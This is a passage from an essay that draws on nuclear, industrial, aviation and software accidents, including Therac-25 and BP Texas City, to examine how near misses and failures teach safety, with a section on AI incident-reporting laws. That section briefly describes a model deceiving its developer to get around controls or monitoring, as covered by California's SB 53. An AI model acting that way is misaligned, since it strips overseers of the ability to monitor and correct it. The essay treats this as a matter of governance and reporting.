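By March 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.7 meltdowns over that period, but five reactors had actually melted down, in three accidents. If the study's rate were correct, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been only about 4 percent. Including partial meltdowns at early reactors, such as the one at the Fermi plant near Detroit in 1966, makes the observed rate even higher.

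The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had defended the study against Lewis. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's figures were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. A factor of four would mean one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, or 2.9 meltdowns worldwide by March 2011. That is close to the actual number of accidents, so the worldwide record fits EPRI's worst case better than its best guess.

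The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, who studied two American power stations. Chernobyl had a very different design, although the reactors at Fukushima were similar to one of the two he analysed. In the United States, only one reactor, at Three Mile Island, has melted down in more than 4,000 reactor-years of commercial operation since the late 1960s. At Rasmussen's rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18 percent, so the American record does not show that he was wrong. It also can't confirm his rate, because when an industry makes accidents rare, it has too little data to check its predictions.

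### Learning from smaller events

Nine months after Three Mile Island, the American companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of equipment faults and mistakes at each power station and sends the lessons to the others, which nobody had done effectively after Davis-Besse. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, also inspect power stations and grade them. The companies have a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one station could lead to the closure of all of them. But INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much it has improved safety.

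Lewis's committee had also recommended studying smaller events more carefully, and in 1979 the NRC began to score them. Aviation has near-miss schemes too, but the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives each event a probability. Analysts take whatever failed as failed, and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining equipment would also have failed to damage the core. In the invented example with a shared cause, a failure of the power lines would score

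0.00108 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 9,000. An analyst who assumed that the diesels failed independently would score the same event at one in 100,000.

The NRC counts out-of-order equipment as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts started with 165 reports from 2024, studied 24 in detail, and found nine precursors. They found a tenth through an inspection. Six of the ten involved diesel generators or their supporting equipment, and one faulty diesel at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted twice because it served two reactors. Another was a defective relief valve on a pressuriser, the same kind of part that stuck open at Three Mile Island.

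The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of outside power accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. Hunter reports no new failure mechanisms in individual components. This record is good evidence that the industry now understands how its equipment usually fails, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. Analysts calculate the risk from each precursor with a model of the power station, so any danger missing from the model will also be missing from the calculated risk.

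### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better engineering could not remove this kind of danger (his theory is summarised in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021). He thought a serious accident would eventually happen in any system whose parts affect one another in ways operators can't follow, if those parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes others. Central control helps people manage tight coupling, but operators facing a strange combination of failures need the freedom to decide for themselves, and Perrow thought an organisation could not provide both.

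Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades without a major accident. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, often with simulators, and let the people closest to a problem make decisions. Shared goals and habits take the place of central control. This answers Perrow's dilemma, but researchers who study only organisations with good records may include some that have just been lucky so far. Simulator training also depends on how realistic the simulator is. The simulator used to train Three Mile Island's operators before the accident could not reproduce the conditions they faced during it.

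Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two sides. An accident may be inevitable in the long run but unlikely during a power station's life, in which case its inevitability hardly matters. The danger grows as a good safety record makes people complacent and daily practice drifts from the written rules.

The three accidents don't fit Perrow's theory very well. The crew at Davis-Besse worked out a similar failure in twenty minutes, so the one at Three Mile Island was not beyond human understanding, though the Davis-Besse case was easier. Chernobyl is a better example of a surprising interaction, but engineers had measured part of it beforehand. At Fukushima, one flood disabled equipment that engineers had treated as independent.

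Engineers had found the stuck valve, the rod effect and the possibility of a very high tsunami before those dangers destroyed reactors, though they had measured the rod effect only under conditions where it was small. This record is encouraging for supporters of finding AI failure mechanisms before accidents happen, but it also shows that people may fail to act on what research finds.

Engineers learned other things only from the accidents. Much less radioactive iodine escaped at Three Mile Island than their models predicted, because most of it stayed in the water. At Fukushima, overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which leaked out of the containment vessels and exploded in the buildings around them, blowing them apart. The designers had filled the vessels with nitrogen to prevent an explosion but had not protected the buildings.

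## Near misses as a source of knowledge about failure

The American nuclear regulator scores near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because reactor accidents are too rare for it to learn enough from them alone. Other industries also have far more near misses than disasters. If both have the same causes, engineers can learn how to prevent disasters by studying near misses. Many safety managers have believed this since the 1930s, but the best-known evidence for it is poor.

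### The accident pyramid

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which greatly influenced workplace safety. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought the minor injuries offered the best clues to the causes of accidents. Many managers went further and assumed that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

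Frank Bird later developed the theory using about 1.7 million reports from roughly 300 companies, according to the business forum Benchmark Six Sigma. Textbooks usually give his ratios as 1 to 10 to 30 to 600, where the 600 are near misses. In the forum's version the 1 is a death, while in other accounts it is a serious injury, which matters a lot to anyone trying to predict deaths.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. The safety consultant Fred Manuele explains in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that attempts to find the original research have failed, and he doubts that the data ever existed. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents, without explaining why or mentioning any new data. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "of the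 same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. He did not write that the ratios came from a study of more than 5,000 cases until the fourth edition, in 1959. By his own ratio, over 4,500 of those accidents would have hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

People also misread the top of the pyramid. Heinrich counted an injury as major if a company reported it to its insurer or to the state, so a cut that needed stitches could qualify. Manuele mentions a safety director whose company in a single year had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work. The director thought this confirmed Heinrich's ratio of 1 to 29, but by Heinrich's definition all 31 cases were major.

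### Why the number of near misses can mislead

Minor events outnumber major ones in almost any industry, which is clear even without Heinrich's data. The value of studying near misses depends on whether minor and major events share causes, and some major events plainly have different causes. Heinrich estimated that 300 of every 330 accidents cause no injury, but a builder who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor is far less likely to escape unhurt.

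Suppose a chemical plant has 300 slips a year, which cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, or one death in ten years. It also has three overpressure events a year, in which the pressure in a vessel rises above its safe limit, and these cause 0.3 deaths a year. The managers halve the number of slips. The plant then has

150 + 3 = 153 near misses a year, instead of 303, and

0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 deaths a year, instead of 0.4.

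Near misses fall by about half, but deaths fall by only an eighth. If the managers had halved the overpressure events instead, deaths would have fallen to 0.25 a year, but the number of near misses would hardly have changed.

The total can even fall while deaths rise. If slips halve and overpressure events rise from three a year to five, near misses fall by almost half, but deaths rise from 0.4 a year to 0.55. In this plant an overpressure event is 300 times as likely to kill somebody as a slip, so adding the two makes little sense. The nuclear regulator's scores don't have this problem.

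American insurance records show a similar pattern. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance for 1999 to 2003, when injury claims of less than $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. A claim's cost is only a rough measure of how badly somebody was hurt, and the figures don't show what employers did to reduce claims. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that serious injuries fall at the same rate as minor ones.

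Manuele accepts that a frequent accident can warn of a fatal one when it involves a lot of energy, as with powered vehicles or live electrical equipment. So near misses can be useful if engineers first sort them by what might have happened next.

### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel with a 113-foot stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people,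 all of them in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180. BP had put some trailers as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), concludes that a very low injury rate had misled BP about the danger of a major accident. The rate did not include deaths. In July 2004, managers told a senior executive that the refinery had its "best ever" injury rate, although three workers died there that year. Leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these releases but did not use them to manage the refinery. Its executives considered stepping in, but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

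The refinery also had near misses involving the blowdown system, which later failed. Between 1994 and 2004 the system caught fire twice and released six clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level. In CSB's view, any of the six clouds could have caused a catastrophe if it had ignited. One formed in February 1994 after another tower in the same unit filled with liquid, which is close to what happened in 2005. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, investigated that release and another from the same month. Its report called for a review of the blowdown system, but nobody signed off the review as complete, and Amoco did not alter the drum or stack in response. Three of the eight incidents did not appear in any incident database.

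In 1992 the federal workplace safety regulator cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe and suggested connecting it to a flare, which burns off vapour safely. It withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack in the unit that later exploded, but it used similar equipment and did not connect it to a flare.

Operators also got used to overfilling the tower. In 15 of the 19 start-ups before the explosion, the liquid rose above the level instrument's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records. None of these start-ups caused an explosion, which may have made the practice look safe.

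Even a recorded near miss could look smaller than it was. In March 2004 a power failure opened relief valves, and a vapour cloud formed. BP's environmental record listed a 3.35-minute release that included 4,015 pounds of hexane, below the 5,000-pound reporting threshold. But according to the unit's logbook, the valves were open for 12 minutes, which at the same rate would have released about 14,000 pounds of hexane.

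Employees had reason not to report incidents. A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key safety risk. After two serious accidents in 2004, the refinery's head had used punishment more to create a "culture of discipline". Workers told outside consultants that investigators were too quick to stop once they found operator error.

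The earlier releases are easier to recognise as warnings now than they were at the time, among hundreds of other leaks. But the unit's blowdown system had been involved in eight serious incidents, some before the 1997 replacement and some after, and a regulator had already objected to a similar design. Here, minor and major events did share a cause, because the old and new equipment both released flammable vapour into the open air, but the injury rate did not measure those releases.

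### How pilots came to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, bad weather forced Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, bound for Washington National Airport, to divert to Dulles. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew, according to ALPA's *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025).

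Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They realised what they had done only after landing, and told United's new internal reporting programme. The airline then warned all its pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for passing such a warning to other airlines. Unlike the TWA crew, the United crew could also explain what they had misunderstood, which is an advantage of studying near misses.

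The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to run the system. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can use it to report anything they think was unsafe.

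NASA's researchers designed the system to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. An analyst removes everything that could identify the person who wrote the report. The FAA may not try to identify that person, and NASA may not tell the FAA who it was. According to NASA, the FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify for this protection. By 2012 NASA had received a million reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality, its programme director told a trade association quoted in *ASRS marks 1 million reports* (Wood, 2012).

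Pilots also needed to see that somebody used their reports. In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with extracts from the reports. An advisory committee from across the industry helped design the system and persuaded union members to use it.

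NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 alone, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting activities in the cockpit during critical stages of flight, and to the development of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs worked with NASA to build a similar system for hospitals.

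Most of this evidence comes from NASA itself, which admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Its paper *ASRS*, from around 2002, also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. If reports of one mistake double, pilots may be making it more often or just be more willing to admit it. NASA can use the reports to find a hazard and understand how it arises, but it needs other data to calculate how often it occurs.

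Many airlines run their own reporting programmes too. These can collect more detail about a company's operations, but the company may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad. Unless it shares what it learns, other airlines remain unaware of the hazards it has found, as TWA was in 1974.

### What AI companies have to report

People who study AI failures disagree on whether to count near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of human rights or damage to property. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts an alleged "near harm event". Another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they are public.

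These databases depend largely on news stories and submissions from the public. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice may make the news, but a fault that a company catches before it hurts anybody probably won't. So a database may accept near misses and still contain few of them. Its editors may also struggle to compare the cases they have. The AI Incident Database offers several ways of classifying incidents, some by cause and some by harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

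New laws require some companies to report failures directly. As they stood in June 2026, they left out most near misses.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They have two days to report disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else on the list. The definition excludes an event that could have killed somebody but did not, so the rule would not have covered an AI equivalent of the United flight.

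California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition depends on harm. Stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or the developer losing control of the model, counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer that lost control of a model and regained it before anybody was hurt would not have to report the incident under that part of the definition.

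The exception is deception, which a California developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. The requirement applies when a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It does not apply when the model does this in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Companies therefore do not have to report every successful experiment, but regulators may not hear about a failure until it happens outside such a test.

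New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, so it covers the same kind of near miss. An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

Sidhu and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI had no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely do. Some researchers at Georgetown University want the law to require reports of all AI incidents, including near misses. The main objection is the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports. NASA's experience suggests that the volume is manageable with enough expert staff, since its experts turn thousands of reports a month into a few dozen alerts.

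Aviation also suggests that a legal duty to report may not be enough. Pilots would not talk to the FAA because it could punish them. An AI company has similar reasons to keep a near miss quiet, since a report could lead to lawsuits or help a competitor. A system modelled on NASA's would need an independent body to receive reports from engineers and users, remove their names and warn other developers. Automated monitoring could not replace those engineers and users. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

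It would also be hard to decide what to count. A fault that makes a model repeat the same mistake for a thousand customers could count as one near miss or a thousand. A developer that simply added up its near misses could repeat BP's error, because a large fall in harmless wrong answers could hide a small rise in attempts to get around its controls.

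## What software accidents have and have not taught

Software does not wear out the way mechanical parts do, by cracking or sticking. If a program fails on its ten-thousandth run, the mistake that caused it was already there on the first. Engineers therefore can't study software failures by measuring how fast a program decays, as they did with axles. They can find and correct a mistake after an accident, but this helps with other programs only if they contain the same kind of mistake.

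### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed three of them. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter evened out the X-rays. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment, which magnets spread out. The target, filter and magnets sat on a turntable, so a patient could receive a concentrated beam if the turntable was in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, left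 many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without explaining where the number came from.

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads; a normal dose is about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire an unspread beam, and the company's engineers said it could not.

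Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators often did, and kept doing so until the machine locked. The patient had received at least 13,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one.

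In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They did not suspect the machine, partly because AECL had just claimed to have made it much safer.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed its radiation detectors. She pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical problem. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another of her patients.

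Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. As Leveson and Turner describe, he found that the fault appeared only if he edited the prescription quickly, and with practice he could produce it at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster.

### A race and a counter

Hager had found a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two tasks finish. One part of the program read the prescription and spent about eight seconds setting magnets. Another part moved the turntable. The fault appeared only if the operator typed fast enough to change X-ray to electron within those eight seconds. The turntable then moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

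AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. AECL was still working on a fuller correction in January 1987, when the machine in Yakima overdosed a second patient because of a different fault.

While the machine was getting ready, the program repeated a setup routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments. The program skipped the check and fired the beam with the turntable in the wrong position, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads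 instead of 86.

A tester pressing "set" at random moments would have had a 1 in 256 chance of revealing the fault on each attempt, and would have needed about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. AECL only had to set the counter to a fixed number, instead of adding one, to correct the fault. An FDA official suspected that the same fault had caused the Hamilton overdose eighteen months earlier, which AECL had blamed on the switch.

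The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, which set off the race condition, but the hardware circuits stopped the beam and protected patients from a fault that nobody knew existed.

Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995) points out that the Therac-25 worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, which led its manufacturer, AECL, to confuse reliability with safety. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA insisted on hardware protection, and AECL added interlocks and the separate turntable device that a consultant had recommended in 1985. The accidents taught engineers to add hardware protection when they can't fully trust software, but taught them much less about how to find the software's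 faults.

### Programs that did what their designers asked

Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, the description of what a program should do. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors.

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store a number in a format with a maximum of 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 flew a different path. The guidance computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier in a common-cause failure. The calculation was not needed after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) explains that the designers had prepared for random hardware faults, and that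 a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

Leveson's *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2004) compares that loss with four others:

- Mars Climate Orbiter: engineers mixed imperial and metric units.
- Mars Polar Lander: the software probably mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres up.
- A Milstar satellite: a wrong constant in its rocket's software left it in a useless orbit.
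- The SOHO solar observatory: controllers lost contact for four months after a series of mistakes in changing its software.

In most of these cases the separate components worked as designed, but their designers had not understood how they would affect one another.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors.

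On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world. The update referred to the 21st item in a list of 20. CrowdStrike's software tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike added a check on the length of the list and began releasing such updates in stages.

### The case that a science did form

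Programmers have names for many of these faults. The Therac-25 counter and the Ariane 5 conversion both overflowed, meaning that a number was too large for the space reserved for it. CrowdStrike's fault was an out-of-bounds read. A public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists hundreds of classes of fault, so a reviewer can look for them in a program that has never failed.

In 2008, Shan Lu and colleagues studied 105 concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, from four large programs including the Apache web server and the Firefox browser's code base. Excluding bugs in which tasks wait for each other forever, 97 percent fitted one of two patterns. Either something interrupted a sequence of steps that the programmer had assumed would run together, or two steps happened in the wrong order. About 92 percent of all 105 bugs appeared reliably if a tester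 forced a particular order on no more than four memory operations. Testers can therefore search for these bugs systematically instead of waiting for the triggering timing to occur by chance.

But naming a class of flaw doesn't eliminate it. Nearly forty years after the Therac-25 accidents, RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) reports that Google fixed 85 flaws in its Android phone software this December, including a race condition and an integer overflow.

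Programmers have come closest to eliminating memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In older languages such as C, the programmer has to prevent these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, has rules about which part of a program may use each piece of memory. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that breaks those rules. While the program runs, Rust also checks that a position in a list exists before reading it. This check would have caught CrowdStrike's bad read, though the software might still have stopped.

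Google began favouring memory-safe languages for new Android code in 2019. *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* (The Tech Tribune) reports that the number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, and their share of Android's security flaws fell from 76 percent to 24 percent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that this share dropped below 20 percent in 2025. Google could do this without rewriting most of the old code because programmers gradually find and fix its remaining flaws.

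Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by then, and Google had found one potential memory flaw in them, before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If such flaws turn up at random, the average could plausibly be as high as about 4.7 flaws, or 0.95 per million lines, which is still roughly a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. The comparison somewhat favors Rust because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

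Rust does not prevent every memory error. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers are responsible for some of the checks. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI scanner to find memory errors in the code that comes with the language. Some of these errors could affect programs written entirely in safe Rust.

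Rust also wouldn't have made the Therac-25 safe. It would have stopped two tasks from changing the same memory without coordination, but a programmer could still have written a task that ignored late edits. With Rust's default release settings, the counter would still have gone from 255 to zero.

Programmers knew about memory errors long before it was practical to remove them from an operating system. The Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet in 1988, but Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors, had no stable version until 2015. Rewriting old code is getting easier. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google used AI to replace an old image library and tested the new version against the old. The AI's translation still needed human oversight.

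### The case that it did not

Software has no equivalent of the Paris law for cracks. Engineers can fit a curve to a program's past failures and extend it, which helps them decide when to stop testing. But they need new data for each program, and they can't use the curve to predict how the program will behave under new conditions.

Testing alone can't fill the gap. In 1991 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed how long it would take to establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Suppose a program fails at random λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

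e^(−λt).

Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so λ must be 10⁻⁹ or less. To be 95 percent confident of this after a test with no failures, engineers need e^(−λt) to be 0.05, which gives

t = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours,

or about 342,000 years. If they tested 1,000 copies at once, they would need 342 years, and they might have to start again after any change to the program. AECL said that it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, which its manager later explained meant hours of use. Even without a single failure, that would have shown only that the software failed less than once in 900 hours.

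Engineers also cannot rely on the voting programs that Leveson criticised to reach such a low rate. She and John Knight tested the idea in 1986, using 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students at two universities had written from the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases more than one version failed, around ten times as many as expected if the errors were independent. The students had worked separately, but they tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

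A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification removes the need for billions of hours of testing. But it would not have saved Ariane 5, whose guidance computer shut down as its specification required.

Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that nobody can give a meaningful probability to a particular software flaw, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it. This is convincing for a flaw that engineers have found, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often a whole class of flaws will occur, as Google has begun to do for memory errors.

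### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson, who had compared software engineering with the early days of steam, later developed a different model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, an accident happens when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if no part breaks. A controller might be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator, and each depends on feedback from whatever it controls.

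Operators, the manufacturer and regulators all lacked good feedback about the Therac-25. The console showed a low dose when the real one was enormous. During the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient. The manufacturer, AECL, had no proper system for following up reports from hospitals. The law at the time did not require hospitals to report accidents, and a government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

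Engineers can also use STAMP before an accident. They list each command a controller can give and ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it too long, or stop it too soon. For MCAS, one dangerous command is to push the nose down when it is not too high. Engineers would then look for possible causes, such as a single false sensor reading.

Leveson and John Thomas write in their 2018 handbook that this method found every accident scenario that older methods such as fault trees found, and many more. In some comparisons, they write, only this method found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's developers, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The method does not estimate the remaining risk, which Leveson would probably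 consider an advantage, given the effect of AECL's numbers in Yakima.

Leveson's best evidence that engineers can manage without such numbers is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results. She reports that the navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, but lost none covered by it in the next 54 years. That record is impressive, but SUBSAFE is decades older than STAMP, so it isn't evidence that STAMP itself works.

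### Software on the four stages

Engineers can characterise a single software fault more precisely than a crack. The Ariane 5 inquiry reproduced the failure in a simulation and reported after 45 days. AECL could eventually identify exactly which passes would return the Therac-25's counter to zero. Investigators can be this precise because people wrote the program and investigators can read it. But once a programmer has corrected the fault, that knowledge has little further use.

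Knowledge about a class of faults lasts longer. Knowledge of memory errors has reached stage four in safe Rust, where the compiler enforces the rule and programmers don't need to know about the Morris worm. The rule prevents these errors but doesn't predict when they would have happened. Knowledge of concurrency bugs is at stage two, since testers can provoke most of them, and partly at stage four, since Rust rules out one kind.

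Engineers' understanding of requirements mistakes has mostly stayed at stage one. They can explain the Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander and 737 MAX accidents very well, but they have no test that would reveal the next such mistake and no rule that reliably prevents it. They also had few of these disasters to compare, whereas programmers learned about memory errors from thousands of minor failures, most of which hurt nobody.

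## Reconstructing a failure in metal and in an AI model

Investigators explained the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 accidents by reading code that people had written. Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line, so investigators have to work backwards from the traces a failure leaves, much as a metallurgist does with a broken axle. Metallurgists can learn a surprising amount from a few square centimetres of broken metal, while AI investigators have far more material but can't trust all of it.

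### Counting loads on a broken surface

A fatigue break usually has a smooth area, where the crack grew slowly, and a rough area, where the remaining metal gave way at once. Rankine could see the difference with the naked eye. Curved lines often cross the smooth area. Engineers call them beach marks because they look like the lines waves leave on sand. They form when the loads change or stop for a while, for instance when a machine stands idle and the newly exposed metal tarnishes. The lines curve around the point where the crack began, so an investigator can follow them back to a rivet hole or a scratch.

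Under an electron microscope, much finer lines called striations may appear between the beach marks. A rising load pulls the crack open and blunts its tip. When the load falls, the tip sharpens again and leaves a tiny ridge. Around 1960, metallurgists applied loads in a known pattern and found the same pattern on the broken surface, which confirmed that one striation could mark one load cycle. A single beach mark can contain thousands of striations.

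Suppose an aircraft cabin broke when a crack in it was 8 millimetres deep, and an investigator measures the spacing of the striations in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Dividing each distance by the average spacing gives the number of loads:

| Depth of the crack | Average spacing | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 mm | 0.2 micrometres | 2,500 |
| 1 to 3 mm | 0.5 micrometres | 4,000 |
| 3 to 8 mm | 2 micrometres | 2,500 |

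If each flight pressurised the cabin once, the crack was half a millimetre deep 9,000 flights before the cabin broke. The investigator can also check the work of an inspector who passed the cabin 5,000 flights before it broke. The crack was 3 millimetres deep 2,500 flights before the break, and it had grown by 0.5 micrometres per flight over the previous 2,500. It was therefore 1.75 millimetres deep at the inspection, and the inspector might well have missed it.

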